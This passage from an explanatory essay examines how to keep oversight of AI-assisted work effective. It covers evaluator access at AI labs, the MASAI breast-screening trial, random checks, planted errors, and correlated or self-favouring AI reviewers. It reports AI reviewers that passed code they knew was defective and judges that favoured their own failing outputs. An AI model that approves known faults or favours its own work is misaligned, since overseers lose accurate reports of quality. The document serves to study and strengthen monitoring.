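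OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. The company said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, though the two have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the program as a voluntary step with credible partners but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

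Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Every outsider who can see unreleased models or training methods is another target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Security concerns can justify secure laptops, background checks and some redactions, but it's harder to see how they justify keeping evaluators away from employees who already know the information.

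The right to disclose limits on access is the best protection these agreements offer. Transluce will publish the requests that OpenAI refuses, so readers should find out if OpenAI narrows its access during the pilot. But this works only as long as OpenAI cares about bad publicity, and a company could decline to renew an agreement that had embarrassed it.

Companies can also influence their evaluators through funding. METR took no payment for its Anthropic assessment and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although Anthropic and OpenAI cover some costs. METR raised around $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August. By contrast, Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture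 on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The US government has begun to set deadlines for this kind of oversight. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

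These deadlines would extend outside review to companies that have not announced anything like METR's access at Anthropic. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the PCAOB sets standards for those audits and inspects the auditors' work. The deadline for the AI auditors comes a month before the one for internal-control standards, so at first each company and its auditor may have to agree on what to check.

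## Which designs keep oversight effective as the work changes?

The auditors whom AI companies have agreed to hire will need a way to tell whether a checkpoint catches errors or only leaves a record, and so will any manager who has just let AI approve code or draft medical notes. Several designs can help. The strongest evidence is for testing a new checkpoint against the old one before removing the old one, as Swedish researchers did for breast cancer screening.

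### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In European screening programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, and AI could replace many of the second readings. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled about 106,000 women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

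*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or more.

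The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is the closest screening comes to a count of escaped errors, although some of these cancers begin to grow only after the X-ray. The table combines figures from Hernström and colleagues with figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

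| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

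Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they did. But a difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, so the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is a stronger claim than the statistics support.

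By the end of follow-up, doctors had found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Many of the extra 65 were probably cancers that the other group's next screening would reveal, but some may have been growths that would never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

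The radiologists didn't simply follow the software. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists in the trial were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%.

The trial tested three uses of AI together, so it can't show which one helped. The AI set how many people read each image, showed them its risk score and marked suspicious spots. The researchers also counted readings, not hours, and a reading with AI marks may take longer. All the images came from one maker's X-ray machines and were analysed with one company's software, in a country that recalls few women for further tests.

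Trials like this are expensive. This one needed about 100,000 women to measure such a rare outcome, and its main result came nearly five years after the first enrollment. A hospital can learn something sooner by adding AI before removing a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score could send an image to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This creates extra work at first, but it lets the hospital see what each reader misses, including the AI, before deciding which one to remove.

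Software teams could run a randomized test much faster, because many faults in code show up within weeks.

### Random checks of the low-risk tier

At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI. Auto-approval removes more human review, since people may never look at items in the low-risk tier. An organization can still monitor that tier by having people review a random sample, ideally without knowing what the AI concluded.

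Suppose a company auto-approves 10,000 items a month, and experts check 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong. By the method for clean samples, this rules out only error rates above about 1%, so up to about 100 faulty items a month could still be getting through, even if the experts never miss a fault. At 15 minutes per item, the checks take 75 hours.

That may be good enough for spelling mistakes in a help page. But suppose one item in 10,000 contains a severe error, such as a change that exposes customers' records. The company then has one such error a month, and the sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks that find no severe error, or reading every item for three months.

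The company could add up its samples over time. After a year of clean checks it would have 3,600, enough to rule out rates above about 0.08%. This works only if the AI reviewer and the work it reviews stay much the same. If the company switches to a new model in July, the checks from January provide little evidence about the new one.

Rare, severe errors therefore need safeguards other than random checks. The company can keep any item that could do severe harm out of the low-risk tier, limit the damage by releasing changes in stages, and set alarms for particular failures, such as an unusual data export. Random checks are better for detecting a common fault that the AI reviewer consistently misses, or a gradual decline in quality.

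Tiering fails when dangerous items look harmless. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the company, which runs network services for websites, decides how many AI agents review a change. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets two, and a large one gets seven or more. Because one line can switch off a permission check, Cloudflare gives a full review to any change that touches files with security-related names, however short. A dangerous line in a file with an innocent name could still get the lightest review.

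Mammography has the same problem. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which used images from Norway's screening program, fewer than half of interval cancers had received the software's top score. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the rest. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, but the finding shows why a screening program should keep counting interval cancers after adopting AI.

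### Planted errors

A random check measures the faults that remain after review. To find out whether reviewers are looking, an organization can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. In airport baggage screening, for example, software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the threat was fake.

Planted faults can also help an organization estimate the total number of real faults, which it usually doesn't know. Suppose a firm plants 50 faults in a month's work, and its reviewers catch 30 of them (60%) along with 30 real faults. If the real faults were as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 50 real faults and the reviewers missed about 20. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The reviewers could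 therefore have missed between about 11 and 36 real faults.

The method may also help reviewers stay vigilant. Planting two faults a week would triple the number to find for a reviewer who sees one real fault a week. Reviewers also get immediate feedback on the planted faults, which they rarely get on the real faults they miss.

The estimate will be wrong if planted faults are easier to catch than real ones. Obvious faults such as a missing bracket are easy to plant, but it is hard to invent a well-written change that does the wrong thing. The best source is probably the organization's own record of errors that review missed, rewritten so that nobody recognizes them. Planted faults also take up reviewers' time, and staff may resent them as traps, particularly if managers use the results to discipline individuals. The faults must never take effect, so a hospital should plant a wrong dose in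 a practice note and not in a patient's record.

Researchers already test AI reviewers by planting errors in the work they check. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Together, two separate reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors.

A pass-or-fail score can hide why a reviewer passed a faulty change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude models reviewing plausible but incorrect code changes sometimes described the defect and passed the change anyway, perhaps because they didn't think the task required the behavior that the defect affected. Clearer requirements might prevent this mistake, but they wouldn't help a reviewer who never noticed the defect. In 216 of 232 rejections, the models gave evidence that a person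 could check, either a specific input and its output or a command they had run and its result.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer. A code reviewer might list what the change should do and which cases could go wrong before opening it. A doctor might write the diagnosis and plan before reading the AI scribe's version.

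Both breast-screening studies initially hid at least some of the AI's results from radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD hid them completely. In MASAI, radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were supposed to switch on the software's marks only at the end of a reading. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early because they hoped readers would search harder in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. Neither study compared radiologists who judged first with radiologists who saw everything at once, so neither shows how much the order matters.

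The evidence for this design is mostly about what happens without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI had missed a cancer. Doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by its mistakes. The studies were small or artificial, but their results are consistent with older evidence that training alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

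Recording reviewers' judgments before they see the AI's answers also shows how the AI affects their decisions. Suppose reviewers judge 200 cases, then see the AI's answers and change their minds on 20. If 14 changes correct a mistake and six introduce one, the AI has helped on balance, and the six show where its errors persuaded reviewers. If the organization kept only the final judgments, it couldn't identify either kind of change.

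Requiring reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's takes extra time, and it fails if they become too attached to that answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, hardly better than the 74% of those who couldn't, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access gained little from good advice even though they didn't have to commit to an answer first. A sensible rule would require reviewers to look again whenever they disagree with the AI, and to give a reason whichever answer they choose.

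Busy reviewers may also skip the first step by quickly typing something to unlock the AI's answer. The organization could look for first answers that are blank, identical or entered within seconds.

### How independent is a second AI reviewer?

Many companies check AI's work with more AI, but the panels of AI judges described earlier often made the same mistakes. Other measurements support this finding.

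*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

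The right answer was therefore usually among the models' answers, but voting often discarded it. An organization could instead have a person review every item on which the models disagree. That would catch more errors, but with 15 models people would have to review a great many items, and it would still miss errors on which all the models agree.

In Song's experiment, a different model found different errors. Replacing one of the two same-model reviews with a review by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, raised the share of planted errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%. But this mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than same-model review.

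Which model writes and which reviews can matter as much as which models are paired. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review their own and each other's. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but couldn't run it. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests.

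| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three solutions and broke 13. Review by the stronger model helped the weaker one a great deal, but having the stronger model write the code alone worked at least as well and cost about half as much. These were self-contained puzzles, and a reviewer that can only comment, or that can run tests, would break less working code. Still, a company that adds a second model for independence should check that it isn't adding a worse reviewer.

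A model may also favor its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could verify. Some models were more than 50% more likely to pass a failing output of their own than another model's. In the worst case, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so when judging code. That ratio is so large partly because, with 97% of its verdicts correct, GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. A panel of five judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

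A model may prefer its own wrong answers mostly because the misunderstanding that produced them also leads it to misjudge them, rather than because of favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges favored the substitute almost as often. On average, the judges' uncertainty about the questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

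The remedy depends on why the AI judge approved a faulty change. If models recognized and favored their own work, hiding who wrote the change or using another company's model would help. If the judge can't solve the task, the organization needs a reviewer that can, or a check that doesn't depend on judgment, such as a test that someone wrote from the original requirements.

Review by the same model can still be useful. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that contained proven security holes and identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. All the code was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. But the result suggests that asking a model specifically to look for security problems can reveal faults it left in the code.

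### When the AI reviewer itself changes

A company can replace an AI reviewer by changing one setting, so it might overlook the change, which it would usually notice with a human reviewer. The evidence it collected on the old AI reviewer may not apply to the new one.

Ona, which sells AI coding tools, treats this as a change of policy. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes the company's rules. An AI agent reviews every pull request. It can approve one by itself only if the change has fewer than 1,000 lines and doesn't touch any of these:

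- database migrations
- the format of data that programs exchange
- infrastructure or test configuration
- login and permission logic
- audit logs or monitoring

Engineers can't classify their own changes as low-risk. The head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or the agent's instructions, and swapping the AI model counts as a material change to the policy.

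Cloudflare can change which model each of its AI reviewers uses while the system is running. That probably helps when a vendor has an outage, but a reviewer may end up approving changes with a different model from the one the company tested.

A new version of mammography software can score images differently from the old one. In the Norwegian images, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. It did no better on interval cancers. MASAI tested the older generation of this software, so a hospital that buys the newer one relies partly on evidence about an earlier version. The new version may well be better, but its scores could also send a different set of images to a single reader.

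A company could check each new model without running a new five-year trial. It could keep a set of past faults, planted errors and sound work, run every new model on it, and compare the results by type of error, because an improved average can hide a new weakness in one area. The set has to stay private and needs regular additions, or it will measure only the mistakes that models used to make. After this test, the company could let the new model comment on work for a few weeks without the power to approve it.

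Requiring special approval to swap models delays improvements, which matters when better models arrive every few months. It also requires the company to know when a model has changed. Song's records, for example, show which model the software requested but not which version the vendor supplied. Still, the rule seems wiser than Stark's claim that governance matters more than the model and that one could "swap the model and the system still works". If he is right, it's hard to see why a swap should need special approval.

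Ona's results show that auto-approval can speed up work, but not whether it is safe. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of pull requests merged in a four-week period rose from 1,316 to 4,149. Ona also reports that weekly releases tripled, from 329 to 1,037, but these figures are the four-week merge counts divided by four, so they aren't separate evidence. Stark gives no figures for reverts or incidents.

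A person still merges every change at Ona, which Stark calls the system's "trust anchor". That person seems to be the change's author, since Stark says engineers who get a quick approval "merge immediately". This makes someone accountable for the change but doesn't add an independent reviewer.

### Limits on volume

All these designs depend on reviewers having enough time. Suppose ten reviewers each spend five hours a week on review, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. They can handle 200 items a week. If AI helps the team produce 600, each item gets five minutes, even though nobody decided to shorten reviews.

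A limit on how many items can wait for each reviewer forces the organization to make that decision openly. It can hire more reviewers, produce less, or move some work to automated review and accept the risk. Meta's daily limit on what each stored prompt can merge works on the same principle. Such limits delay work, and the people whose work is waiting will press for exceptions.

People also adapt to whatever the limit counts. A limit on the number of pull requests encourages engineers to write bigger ones, while a limit on lines encourages them to split one change into several that are harder to judge separately. Stark thinks Ona's criteria have led engineers to write smaller, more focused changes, which would be a benefit, but gives no measurements of their size.

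The company with the 2x target measured success by the number of merged pull requests, and it could have added a target for review depth. Comment counts and review time are poor measures of depth, because reviewers can write empty comments and leave a page open. The share of planted faults that reviewers catch is harder to fake. Managers might let output grow only as long as that share stays at 60%. To detect a fall to 40% reliably, they would need about 100 planted faults before the change and 100 after it, so a small team might have to wait months for a result.

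Repeating a review doesn't necessarily make it more thorough. Song describes an earlier experiment in which a model that reviewed the same work again in the same session raised 62% more false alarms without finding more errors.

Emergencies will sometimes justify skipping review. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can write "break glass" to force an approval whatever the AI found, and the system records each use. Managers can use these records to check whether overrides are still rare. If overrides double in a busy quarter, the limit on volume has probably stopped working.

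### Is it enough to require a human by law?

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

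These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Whether Article 14 applies to such a system could therefore depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Ordinary code review and content moderation aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

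Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. The requirement then creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will supervise it, and blame that person when it fails.

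Article 14 partly addresses this, because it requires effective oversight and not just a human signature. But an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still be affected by it, as the doctors with AI training were. The same 2026 regulation also weakened the Act's training rule. Organizations once had to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

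Defenders of these rules can reply that catching errors is only one reason to require a person. Someone refused a loan needs somebody who can hear an objection, explain the decision and change it. European data protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention in many fully automated decisions and to contest the result. Naming the person responsible for a decision also makes it harder for an organization to blame the computer. Appeals over deleted posts show that this right is valuable but limited, since a hurried reviewer who confirms the model's answer provides human intervention in name only.

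This reply justifies keeping a person in the process, but it doesn't show that the person makes the system safer. It is also unfair to hold someone responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. MASAI is close to the kind of evidence Green has in mind, but few town councils could run a trial with 100,000 people. They could still plant errors in old cases, give those cases to the staff who would supervise the system, and publish how many errors the staff caught.
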